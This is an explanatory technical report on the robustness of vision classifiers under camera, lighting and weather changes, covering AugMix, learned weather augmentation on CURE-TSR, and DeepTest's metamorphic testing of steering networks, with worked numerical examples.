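### A second laboratory gets a different result

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with printed pictures. They printed 20 of the 1,000 pictures at a small and a large size, and photographed each print with a wide and a zoomed view under five levels of light. They used the same 27 manual settings but a different camera. They also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of light, with 288 manual settings.

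The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the same 12 model versions. The last two columns use settings that could only be chosen with hindsight. One uses a single fixed setting for everything, and the other uses the best setting for each model and picture.

| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES (television) | 59.8 | 85.6 | 73.4 | 95.4 |
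| ImageNet-ES Diverse (printed) | 34.2 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, 20 pictures only | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |
| Four real objects | 62.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 | 97.9 |

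Across all their own set-ups, automatic exposure did slightly better than Lens on average, and clearly better with the four objects. On the original photographs of the same 20 pictures, Lens was ahead by about 21 points. Changing the print size alone changed accuracy with automatic exposure by more than 25 points.

Yuan and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The automatic photographs in ImageNet-ES Diverse often look dark, perhaps because the camera measured the light over the whole frame, most of it white sheet, and reduced the exposure. The printed picture takes up well under 1% of the frame, but automatic exposure was still competitive in Yuan and colleagues' set-up with the small print and the wide view, where the picture was about as small. Differences between the cameras, the printing or the lamps may also have mattered, and the study cannot separate their effects.

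On the full printed collection, one well-chosen fixed setting scored within 1.5 points of Lens, so most of the gain there came from avoiding bad automatic exposure and little from adapting to each scene. Adapting mattered more with the television, and Yuan and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Their samples are also small. The four objects under three lights gave each model only 12 cases, so one answer changes its score by more than eight points.

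They see the last column as a sign that better control of the camera could still raise accuracy a lot. The estimate is generous, because a picture counts as correct if even one of its 27 photographs (288 for the objects) gets the right label, and some of those labels will be right by luck. On ImageNet-ES, this score is higher than the models' 90.7% on the original pictures.

### Several settings and a vote

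Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, work first posted in December 2025, apply the idea to CLIP. Their method, MVP, doesn't trust confidence to pick a single photograph. It first looks for the photographs that resemble ordinary pictures inside the network, using the score

$$S_i=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{l=1}^{3}\Big(\|\mu_{i,l}-\mu_l\|^2+\|\sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_l\|^2\Big)$$

For photograph $i$, $\mu_{i,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{i,l}$ are the averages and variances of the signals in layer $l$, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the usual values for ImageNet pictures. A score closer to zero means a more ordinary photograph. MVP keeps the five best-scoring photographs, adds 63 cropped or flipped copies of each, and keeps only the 3% of these images on which CLIP is most certain. It then chooses the label by a vote among CLIP's predictions for the remaining images.

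MVP correctly labelled 87.9% of the television pictures and 67.3% of the printed ones. Plain CLIP scored 49.0% and 37.7% with automatic exposure, and 82.5% and 61.1% with Lens. But MVP starts from a version of CLIP with extra training, which scored 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens, so MVP's gain over Lens on the same model is about three points. A vote among all 27 photographs, without choosing five, already gave 87.3% and 66.4%.

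Im and colleagues also tried the easier remedy of editing photographs after capture. They took methods that adapt CLIP using altered copies of a photograph, and also varied the hue, saturation and brightness of the copies. With automatic exposure, this lowered one method's accuracy from 55.7% to 49.7% on the television pictures and made almost no difference on the printed ones. These results fit the explanation that detail is lost at capture, but poorly chosen edits could also produce them.

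MVP's advantage over automatic exposure was measured on the two collections that Yuan and colleagues question, and it may be smaller with another camera. MVP also needs a still scene, and Im and colleagues recommend it for surveillance cameras, inspection and surgery. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) instead trains the model to represent the lighting explicitly. It calls solutions in the camera often impractical because of their cost or the several exposures they require.

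## AugMix and learned weather, two ways to train on altered images

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as blurred ones, so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. But the network may learn to ignore only that one alteration. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) starts from two earlier papers that found this problem. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) found that training on some kinds of blur can fail to help with other kinds, or even with the same kind at different settings. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) found the same problem with other distortions, which occurs because networks tend to memorise the particular distortion in their training pictures.

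AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a network on images altered by a wide variety of simple edits, deliberately excluding the corruptions used in testing, in the hope of making the network steadier in general. Learned weather instead assumes that the engineer knows which condition to expect, such as snow, and uses a second network to produce realistic training images of it.

### How AugMix alters a picture

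AugMix takes its edits from AutoAugment, an older method that searches for useful combinations of edits. The edits include rotating the picture, shifting it sideways, posterising it (reducing the number of brightness levels) and solarising it (inverting the bright pixels). Hendrycks and colleagues removed the edits that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, because these overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur.

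For each training picture, the program builds three chains. A chain consists of one to three randomly chosen edits applied in sequence, each at a random strength, so a rotation may be 2 degrees one time and 15 the next. The program then blends the three results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original:

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x),\qquad x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$$

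Here $x$ is the original picture and $\text{chain}_i(x)$ is the result of chain $i$. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. By default, every permitted set of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$.

A pale pixel on a speed-limit sign might have a value of 0.80 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first chain rotates the picture, which moves the edge of a black digit onto this pixel and gives it a value of 0.20. The second chain posterises the picture, which rounds the pixel down to 0.75. The third shifts the picture, so that a neighbour with a value of 0.70 takes the pixel's place, then solarises it, which turns 0.70 into 0.30. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 0.10 + 0.225 + 0.06 = 0.385. If $m$ is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.385, or about 0.63. In the finished picture, the sign is still clearly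 visible, with fainter, displaced copies on top.

Blending several short chains of edits gives variety while limiting the damage to the picture, and mixing in the original limits it further. A single long chain would also give variety, but the picture soon degrades until it no longer looks like anything a camera would record.

The edits still need care, because they can change the correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues show that swapping the colours in a picture of a bird can turn it into a different species. Even mirroring can change the meaning of a traffic sign, since a mirrored "no left turn" is a "no right turn". When Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added randomly flipped signs to their training pictures in *CURE-TSR*, average accuracy fell by almost 7%.

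### A penalty for changing the answer

The blended pictures are only half of the method. For every training picture, the program makes two different blends and passes all three versions through the network. It then adds a penalty if the network's probabilities for the three versions differ:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original picture, whose correct label is $y$. $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several sets of probabilities disagree, and $\lambda$ sets how much the disagreement counts. To calculate it, the program averages the three sets of probabilities into $M$ and measures how far each lies from that average:

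$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac13\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}$$

Suppose there are only two labels, "50" and "80", and the sign is a 50. The network gives "50" a probability of 0.8 on the original, 0.6 on one blend and 0.4 on the other. The average is 0.6. The three predictions' distances from that average are about 0.092, 0 and 0.081, and the divergence is their mean, 0.058. The ordinary loss on the original is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If $\lambda$ is 10, the disagreement adds 0.58 and the total is 0.80, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement. If the network had given "50" a probability of 0.8 on all three versions, the penalty would have been zero.

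A network could also avoid the penalty by giving every picture the same answer, but then the ordinary loss would be high.

### What AugMix gained on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with AugMix and several other methods and tested them on ImageNet-C. They ran AutoAugment without the edits that overlap with ImageNet-C. Patch Uniform adds noise to random regions of the training pictures, and MaxBlur pooling smooths the signals inside the network. Another method uses the painted pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, who replaced the texture of photographs with that of paintings. A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better.

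| Training | Clean accuracy, % | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| Patch Uniform | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Painted pictures | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment | 77.2 | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and painted pictures | 74.8 | 64.9 |

AugMix improved the score for all 15 corruptions and, unusually, also raised clean accuracy. Adding the painted pictures reduced the corruption error further but lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 80.6 here and 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's original test, so the fair comparison is between rows of this table. The paper gives a training length of 180 passes through the pictures only for the AugMix and AutoAugment networks, and longer training may explain part of their advantage.

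The answers also changed less often between slightly different frames. On ImageNet-P, which measures this, the rate fell from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's.

AugMix also made the network's confidence more reliable. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%. On corrupted versions of the small CIFAR-10 pictures, one measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.0% to 8.5%, averaged over four network designs. This matters for a car that slows down when its classifier's confidence is low, because the car won't slow down if the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

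Tests that remove parts of the method suggest that variety in the edits accounts for most of the improvement. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinarily trained network was wrong 26.9% of the time. A single random chain of edits lowered this to 17.0%, blending several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for inconsistency lowered it to 11.2%.

### Edits that resemble the test

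On ImageNet-C, AugMix helped most with low contrast, reducing Corruption Error from 79 to 58, and motion blur, reducing it from 84 to 66. Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded contrast edits and blur from the training. But a blend of shifted copies looks a lot like motion blur, and blending light areas with dark ones probably lowers contrast.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked how much of the success of such methods comes from this resemblance. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained one network for each type of edit and tested each network on motion blur. Edits that move the picture helped a lot, but edits that change its colours didn't help.

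To measure resemblance, they needed a distance between two kinds of alteration. They took a network with ordinary training and read off the signals in its last hidden layer, which summarise a picture as a list of numbers. An alteration $t$ gets its own list by averaging how much it changes these signals over a fixed sample of pictures $x$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

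Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of signals for picture $x$. Two alterations that change the signals in the same way are close together, even if one shifts pixels and the other smears them.

A training method such as AugMix produces many different alterations $a$, and a corruption varies too, since the streaks of snow fall differently each time. Mintun and colleagues define the minimal sample distance as the distance from the average corruption to the closest of the sampled alterations:

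$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, the average corruption is at (4, 1), and the training method produces alterations at (0, 0), (1, 3) and (4, 0). Their distances from the average corruption are 4.1, 3.6 and 1, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three alterations is at (1.7, 1), which is 2.3 away. Using that distance instead would make the method look less suitable than it is.

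The closest sample matters more than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

They then trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple edits, using 100,000 sampled alterations to calculate each distance. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, combinations closer to the corruption tended to give fewer errors (rank correlation above 0.6). Solarising reduced the distance to impulse noise because both add bright pixels. The measure failed for brightness, perhaps because the effect of a single overall shift in brightness varies too much between pictures for these signals to capture.

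Leaving the tested corruption out of training does little to keep the test fair if a similar corruption stays in, as Yin and colleagues found with impulse noise.

### Ten unfamiliar corruptions

If AugMix does well partly because its edits resemble the test corruptions, it should do worse on corruptions that resemble none of its edits. Mintun and colleagues therefore built 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide parts of the picture. They kept the ten furthest from the 15 in ImageNet-C, measuring the distance between averages, and set the strengths so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results of any other training method, so they did not select against AugMix in particular.

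The table gives error rates in per cent, not mCE, so the two sets are comparable. The last two columns give the reduction in error compared with ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds random speckle to square patches of the training pictures. ANT learns which noise is hardest for the network. DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside a network and turns the result back into a picture.

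| Training | Errors, ImageNet-C | Errors, ten new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Painted pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
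| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage. AugMix and Patch Gaussian had looked equally good on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. (The networks in the last three rows are ready-made ones with different training settings.)

The new corruptions are not simply harder than those in ImageNet-C, since an ordinary network did slightly better on them. So did three of five other strong networks that don't rely mainly on data augmentation, and the remaining two did only slightly worse.

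AugMix's remaining gain is also uneven. It cut the error rate under a new corruption called blue noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for almost half of its total gain on the new set. Under "inverse sparkles", the error rate only fell from 76.7% to 76.4%, and under two other corruptions it rose slightly. Mintun and colleagues admit that blue noise is similar in concept to the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, so their measure may have overestimated the distance between them. With blue noise and a checkerboard pattern excluded, AugMix had an error rate of 54.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian then performed practically the same as ordinary training.

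A buyer who reads only the ImageNet-C score would therefore expect too much from any of these methods. Mintun and colleagues compare the edits to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, which ordinary machine learning keeps separate. Both sets are tiny here, and researchers who adjust their edits until the score improves are probably fitting the test. Mintun and colleagues propose holding back a group of dissimilar corruptions until the end.

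Data augmentation still helps on unfamiliar corruptions. AugMix beat ordinary training by five points on corruptions chosen to be unlike the familiar ones. Adding many unrelated edits did little harm as long as one edit resembled the corruption being tested, which is a good argument for methods with broad variety. Resemblance doesn't explain every loss, because the gain from training on painted pictures also shrank, even though those pictures look like none of the corruptions in either set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training helps mainly against fine-grained changes, which are rarer in the new set.

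All of these tests use altered files, so they also don't show how well AugMix works with a real camera. Baek and colleagues found that retraining with AugMix and DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-C but not with real changes in light and exposure. Mintun and colleagues did not study real photographs, but their explanation would fit this result, since the training edits resemble the simulated corruptions and may not resemble a badly exposed picture. They give glare as an example of a condition in which a system could fail despite scoring well on the usual tests.

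### Turning a clear sign into a snowy one

If resemblance matters this much, an engineer who expects snow should train on images that look like snow, but it is hard to get enough of them. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, point out that no formula describes how a given street sign would look in a snowstorm, whereas a rotation can be written as one. They proposed learning the change from examples.

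The method needs one set of pictures of signs in clear weather and another of signs in snow. The pictures don't need labels. The two sets also don't need to show the same signs, which is a big advantage because few people have photographed the same sign from the same place in both conditions.

For most of their experiments, Robey and colleagues used MUNIT, an existing program that converts pictures from one style to another. Its encoder turns a picture into two lists of numbers. One list is meant to describe the content (a round sign with "50" on it) and the other the style (clear or snowy, and how snowy). A decoder turns the two lists back into a picture. To make a snowy version, the program encodes a clear picture, keeps the content, replaces the style with a random snowy one and decodes the result.

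The program is trained to meet three requirements. It has to rebuild an ordinary picture from its two lists. It has to recover the same lists from a converted picture, which makes it less likely to turn a 50 into an 80. And it has to produce converted pictures that a second network, trained to detect them, mistakes for pictures from the snowy pile.

The conversion program doesn't use the labels, so it may change the number on a sign. The classifier could then be trained on a picture of an 80 labeled "50". The converter's quality therefore affects whether the labels stay correct, as well as how realistic the pictures look. Robey and colleagues saved a converter at eight stages of its training and trained classifiers with each version. The earliest version produced random noise, and its classifier did about as well as one trained without converted pictures. Accuracy rose as the converter improved.

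### Average snow or the hardest snow

The finished converter is a function $G(x,\delta)$ that takes a clear picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $\delta$, usually eight for traffic signs. Different values of $\delta$ might give a dusting or a blizzard. Robey and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(G(x_j,\delta),\,y_j;\,w\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the classifier, $\ell$ for its loss, $x_j$ and $y_j$ for one of $n$ pictures and its label, and $\Delta$ for the permitted values of $\delta$. In words, the classifier should make as few errors as possible on the snow that is hardest for it. This has the same form as training on adversarial perturbations, but the search runs over kinds of snow instead of small changes to pixels.

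Nobody can solve the inner search exactly, so they offer three approximations:

- Random weather (which they call model-based data augmentation, or MDA) ignores the search and trains on converted pictures with random values of $\delta$.
- Worst-of-several weather (model-based robust training, MRT) draws several values, usually ten, and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- Searched weather (model-based adversarial training, MAT) starts with one value and changes it step by step in the direction that raises the loss.

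Suppose three random values produce three versions of a clear image of a 50 sign, one with light flurries (loss 0.2), one with heavy flakes (0.9) and one half hidden by grey streaks (1.6). Random weather trains on all three. Worst-of-several weather trains only on the streaked version, because it has the highest loss. Searched weather might start from the flurries and thicken them until the digits are barely readable. All three methods also train on the clear original.

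Training on the hardest alterations doesn't always produce the best classifier. On photographs of house numbers with changed brightness, the searched version scored 81.9% with one search step and 75.6% with five. The worst-of-several version improved slightly, from 81.2% with one draw to 83.2% with twenty. In Robey and colleagues' pseudocode, the program compares the total loss of a whole batch of pictures, not the loss of each picture. That would make the worst-of-several version milder than its name suggests, because hard and easy alterations largely even out within a batch.

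### What the learned weather achieved

Robey and colleagues tested the method most fully on CURE-TSR, a collection by Temel and colleagues that shows traffic signs under conditions such as snow, rain and haze at five severities. They trained the converter on clear pictures and pictures of severity 2, then tested the classifiers at severities 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks directly on labelled pictures of severity 2.

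At severity 5, the worst-of-several version raised accuracy from 60.9 to 70.7% in snow, from 66.9 to 74.8% in rain and from 47.5 to 70.1% in haze. At severity 3, the gain was only 1.5 points in snow, but in rain it was about as large as at severity 5, and in haze it was larger (28.7 points). These gains are surprising because the ordinary networks were given the correct labels for the severity 2 pictures and the converter was not. A likely reason is that the converter can produce many versions of each sign, some probably with harsher weather than any of its training pictures.

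For the full benefit, the weather in training still has to resemble the weather in the test. A network trained only on clear signs scored 52.0% on snowy CURE-TSR signs. Training with random weather raised this to 74.5% when the converter had learned snow from other CURE-TSR pictures, but only to 62.2% when it had learned snow from ImageNet-C. The second gain was less than half the first, although a person would call both snow. This agrees with what Mintun and colleagues found for simple edits.

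The comparison with AugMix on ImageNet-C is less convincing. Robey and colleagues used 50 of the labels, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Their AugMix network scored 1.1% in snow, 0.7% under changed contrast and 0.6% under changed brightness. Something probably went wrong in the training or the scoring, because these scores are worse than guessing and Hendrycks and colleagues had measured clear gains under these corruptions. In fog, where its score looks plausible, AugMix was ahead, 29.1% to 24.6%.

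Even with a sound AugMix score, the comparison would be uneven, because the converter had trained on the same corruption used in the test, although on pictures with other labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions is meant to exclude this advantage. The result is still useful to an engineer who knows to expect snow, but it is weak evidence about conditions that nobody expected.

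### Where the snow in CURE-TSR comes from

CURE-TSR stands for "challenging unreal and real environments for traffic sign recognition". The collection has about 2.2 million pictures of 14 types of sign. Some show real signs, filmed in Belgium from a van with eight cameras on its roof. Others show signs in a simulated town built in Unreal Engine 4, a program for making video games.

In CURE-TSR, the word "real" applies only to the signs. Temel and colleagues added the snow, rain, haze and other conditions afterwards with Adobe After Effects, a program for visual effects in films, so the snow and rain are corruptions as this report uses the term. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), by the same team, does the same with whole street scenes, using the original Belgian videos as the baseline and adding the conditions at different levels.

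These weather effects are more elaborate than the ones in ImageNet-C. For haze, the team combined several filters and adjusted their position by hand in each frame to give a sense of depth. For rain, simulated drops appear all over the scene and cover parts of the sign even at severity 1. But the effects apply to the whole frame of a finished video, after the camera has set its exposure, and they probably don't reproduce wet snow stuck to one half of a sign.

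Temel and colleagues also tried simple data augmentation. They took 20 large training pictures of each type of sign and added copies altered with 11 of the conditions, 3,080 pictures in total. Average accuracy fell by 0.45%, although the test used the same conditions. When they instead added simulated signs with those conditions, accuracy rose in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and condition, usually by a few per cent. The simulated set had more than ten times as many distinct pictures of each sign, with new angles and lighting. Training on many copies of a few signs seems to teach a network about those signs rather than about conditions such as rain.

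Accuracy in haze also rose, although none of the simulated pictures contained haze. The team attributes this to effects, such as smoothing and overexposure, that haze shares with conditions in the training pictures. So the failures that opened this line of research are not inevitable, and training on one alteration can help with another, depending on how much the two have in common.

### Snow and rain compared in 2026

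In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared the methods on CURE-TSR. They used a small network with two convolutional layers and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and trained every version five times. Each test set has 3,334 pictures per severity, the same number as Temel and colleagues' test set of real signs, so the tests probably show filmed signs with rendered weather. The training set has 19,610 clear pictures, while the original had only 7,292 real ones, so many of them may come from the simulator.

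The team measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a network is 80% confident about each of 100 signs and right about 60 of them, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

The table gives results in per cent at severity 5. The three learned versions trained on images made at the converter's harshest setting, and adversarial training used small pixel changes.

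| Training | Accuracy, snow | Accuracy, rain | Calibration error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | below 70 | 57.9 | above 30 |
| Adversarial training | below 70 | 54.0 | above 30 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 | 54.6 |
| Random weather | 76.1 | 59.2 | 20 to 22 |
| Worst-of-several weather | 76.2 | 59.5 | 20 to 22 |
| Searched weather | 75.8 | 62.8 | 20.6 |

Training on learned weather clearly helped in snow, and random snow worked as well as the hardest snow. There was little to gain in mild snow, since even adversarial training reached 96.6% accuracy at severity 2, compared with 97.2% for the best combination of methods.

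In heavy rain, the network trained on random weather was only 1.3 points more accurate than the one trained on clear pictures, although its confidence was much more realistic. The converter's setting mattered more than the choice of method. With the milder setting of 2, random weather reached 66.1% in the heaviest rain and searched weather 70.2%, both well above the results with the harsh setting. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues do not establish why. The harsh setting may hide so much of the sign that the network has little left to learn from. In snow at severity 5, however, the harsh setting was two to three points better for some methods, so an engineer would have to try both.

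AugMix did much worse than no augmentation, and in rain it was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The team tested it without its penalty for inconsistency, but leaving that out made a difference of only about two points on CIFAR-10, so it probably doesn't explain a loss of 28 points. The result also conflicts with AugMix's improvement under all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Small pictures, a small network and the fine detail of traffic signs may all have contributed, but the study doesn't separate their effects. As in Robey and colleagues' comparison, the converter, unlike AugMix, was made for the condition being tested.

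The methods differ mainly in how much computation they need during training. Random weather needs one conversion per picture. The worst-of-several version needs ten, and the searched version needs ten search steps, each passing through both the converter and the classifier. Measured training time was longest for the searched version, followed by worst-of-several, random weather, adversarial training and ordinary training. After training, the converter is no longer needed, and every version runs equally fast in the car.

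In the paper's abstract, the team recommends random weather as the faster choice, with no statistically significant loss of performance. That holds for three of the four comparisons. In snow, accuracy differed by 0.3 points between random and searched weather, which could easily be chance. In rain, searched weather was 4.1 points more accurate, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. A maker that cares about heavy rain therefore has a reason to use searched weather, even though it is slower.

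Neither Robey and colleagues nor Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested their networks on photographs taken in real snow or rain. Their converters learned from the artificial snow of After Effects or ImageNet-C, and the tests used the same kind of snow, except in the trials where Robey and colleagues moved snow from one collection to another. The loss of benefit in those trials suggests that a network trained on After Effects snow could lose much of its advantage outdoors. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that high accuracy on standard traffic-sign collections may not carry over to real driving.

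The best evidence for real conditions comes from a test of lighting. Robey and colleagues sorted the photographs in the German traffic sign collection by average brightness, trained the converter to turn dark ones into bright ones, and tested networks on unaltered bright photographs. A network trained only on the dark photographs labelled 40.3% of the bright ones correctly. Training with random changes in light raised this to 48.3%, and training with searched changes raised it to 64.8%. For contrast, random changes did better than searched ones, at 69.4% against 55.1%, compared with 44.5% without the converter.

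A carmaker could do the same for snow by training the converter on ordinary winter footage from its own cameras, since the converter needs neither labels nor matching pairs. People would only have to label the snowy photographs set aside for the test.

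## DeepTest and other programs that search for failures

A test picture is of little use until someone has supplied the correct answer, which is slow work. Annotators outlined every object in the street scenes of the Cityscapes collection, and Sielemann and colleagues cite an average of 90 minutes to outline and check each picture. A network that steers a car often has no single correct answer to match, because a driver can take the same bend slightly wider or tighter. Software testers call the lack of a reliable correct answer the test oracle problem.

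### Comparing two answers

A metamorphic test avoids the problem by comparing a program's answers to two related inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, illustrate this with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7 but does know that sin(−x) = −sin(x). If the program's results for 0.7 and −0.7 aren't opposites, it has a bug. The general form is

$$p\big(f_I(i)\big)=f_O\big(p(i)\big)$$

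where $p$ is the program, $i$ is an input, $f_I$ is a change to the input and $f_O$ is the change that should follow in the output. In the sine example, both changes reverse the sign.

When rain falls on a road, the steering angle should stay nearly the same. Suppose a network steers 4 degrees to the left on a photograph of a dry road. The tester adds artificial rain to the photograph and allows a difference of 3 degrees. The network passes if it now steers 5 degrees to the left, but fails if it steers 9 degrees to the right. If it fails, the tester knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, even without knowing the correct angle.

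The test can't detect an error that both answers share, so a network that always steered straight ahead would pass every time. The test also works only if the change doesn't affect the correct answer, and artificial rain that hides the edge of the road might affect it.

### How DeepTest alters the pictures

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks from a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The networks output a steering angle, not a label, so their error counts can't be compared with a classifier's. Rambo, which came second, uses the differences between three successive frames. Chauffeur came third and takes the previous 100 frames into account. Epoch came sixth and uses one frame at a time.

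DeepTest changes a frame's brightness or contrast, blurs it, or shifts, enlarges, slants or rotates it. It also adds fog and rain with filters from Adobe Photoshop. All nine changes are corruptions, because they alter a finished picture. Some, such as a rotation of 30 degrees, go well beyond what a camera fixed to a car would record.

There are too many combinations of these changes to try them all, so DeepTest picks combinations with the help of a measure called neuron coverage:

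$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{neurons activated by at least one test picture}}{\text{all neurons in the network}}$$

A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units. It counts as activated if its output, scaled to the other outputs in its layer, exceeds 0.2. Testers of ordinary software use a similar measure when they try to run every part of a program's code at least once.

DeepTest applies two random changes to a photograph, each at a random strength. If the altered picture activates neurons that no earlier test picture had activated, DeepTest keeps it, alters it further and gives priority to the changes that worked. After too many failed attempts, it moves on to another picture.

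100 unaltered frames activated 46% of the neurons in Chauffeur's convolutional part. Adding 7,000 pictures with one change each raised this to 75%, while the guided search reached 88% with only 254 pictures.

It is less clear that activating more neurons uncovers more errors. Tian and colleagues argue that neuron coverage (the share of neurons activated) reflects how varied a network's behaviour is, since it correlates with the steering angle. But the correlation was strong only for Epoch (0.78) and was about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo. The paper also compares guided and unguided pictures by coverage, not by the number of errors they uncovered.

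### 6,339 errors and 130 false alarms

A rule that the angle must not change at all would reject almost every picture. DeepTest therefore allows an error in proportion to the network's usual error:

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the angle that the human driver chose in frame $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered frame, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's average squared error on unaltered frames. The tester sets the tolerance by choosing $\lambda$. Unlike a test that only compares two outputs, this rule needs a correct answer, but DeepTest reuses the driver's angle from the original frame for every altered version.

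The rule is lenient. The networks output the steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1, representing 25 degrees to either side. Chauffeur's average squared error was 0.06, so with a $\lambda$ of 5 the limit was 0.30, whose square root is 0.55, or almost 14 degrees. Epoch was less accurate on unaltered frames, with an average squared error of 0.10, so it could be almost 18 degrees off before DeepTest counted an error. A low error count can therefore mean that a network was inaccurate to begin with.

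With a $\lambda$ of 5, DeepTest reported these errors:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Combinations from the guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its tables agree on the figures above.)

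Almost two-thirds of the errors come from one network, Rambo, in fog. Rambo works with differences between frames, which fog may have weakened or distorted. The totals also depend heavily on the tolerance, $\lambda$. Raising it from 1 to 10 cuts the errors in fog from 9,018 to 2,801 and in rain from 6,133 to 63.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the network's steering was safe. They admit this judgement is subjective. The share was higher for the simple changes, at 27 of 330, or about 8%.

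The count would have been higher without a filter. DeepTest counts errors from a simple change only if the network's average error stays close to its usual level, within 0.03 in the table above. The filter is meant to exclude changes such as a large rotation, after which the driver's original steering angle may no longer be correct. But it also excludes any brightness level at which the network fails on most frames, so the count of 330 may leave out the worst failures. Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog, rain or combinations.

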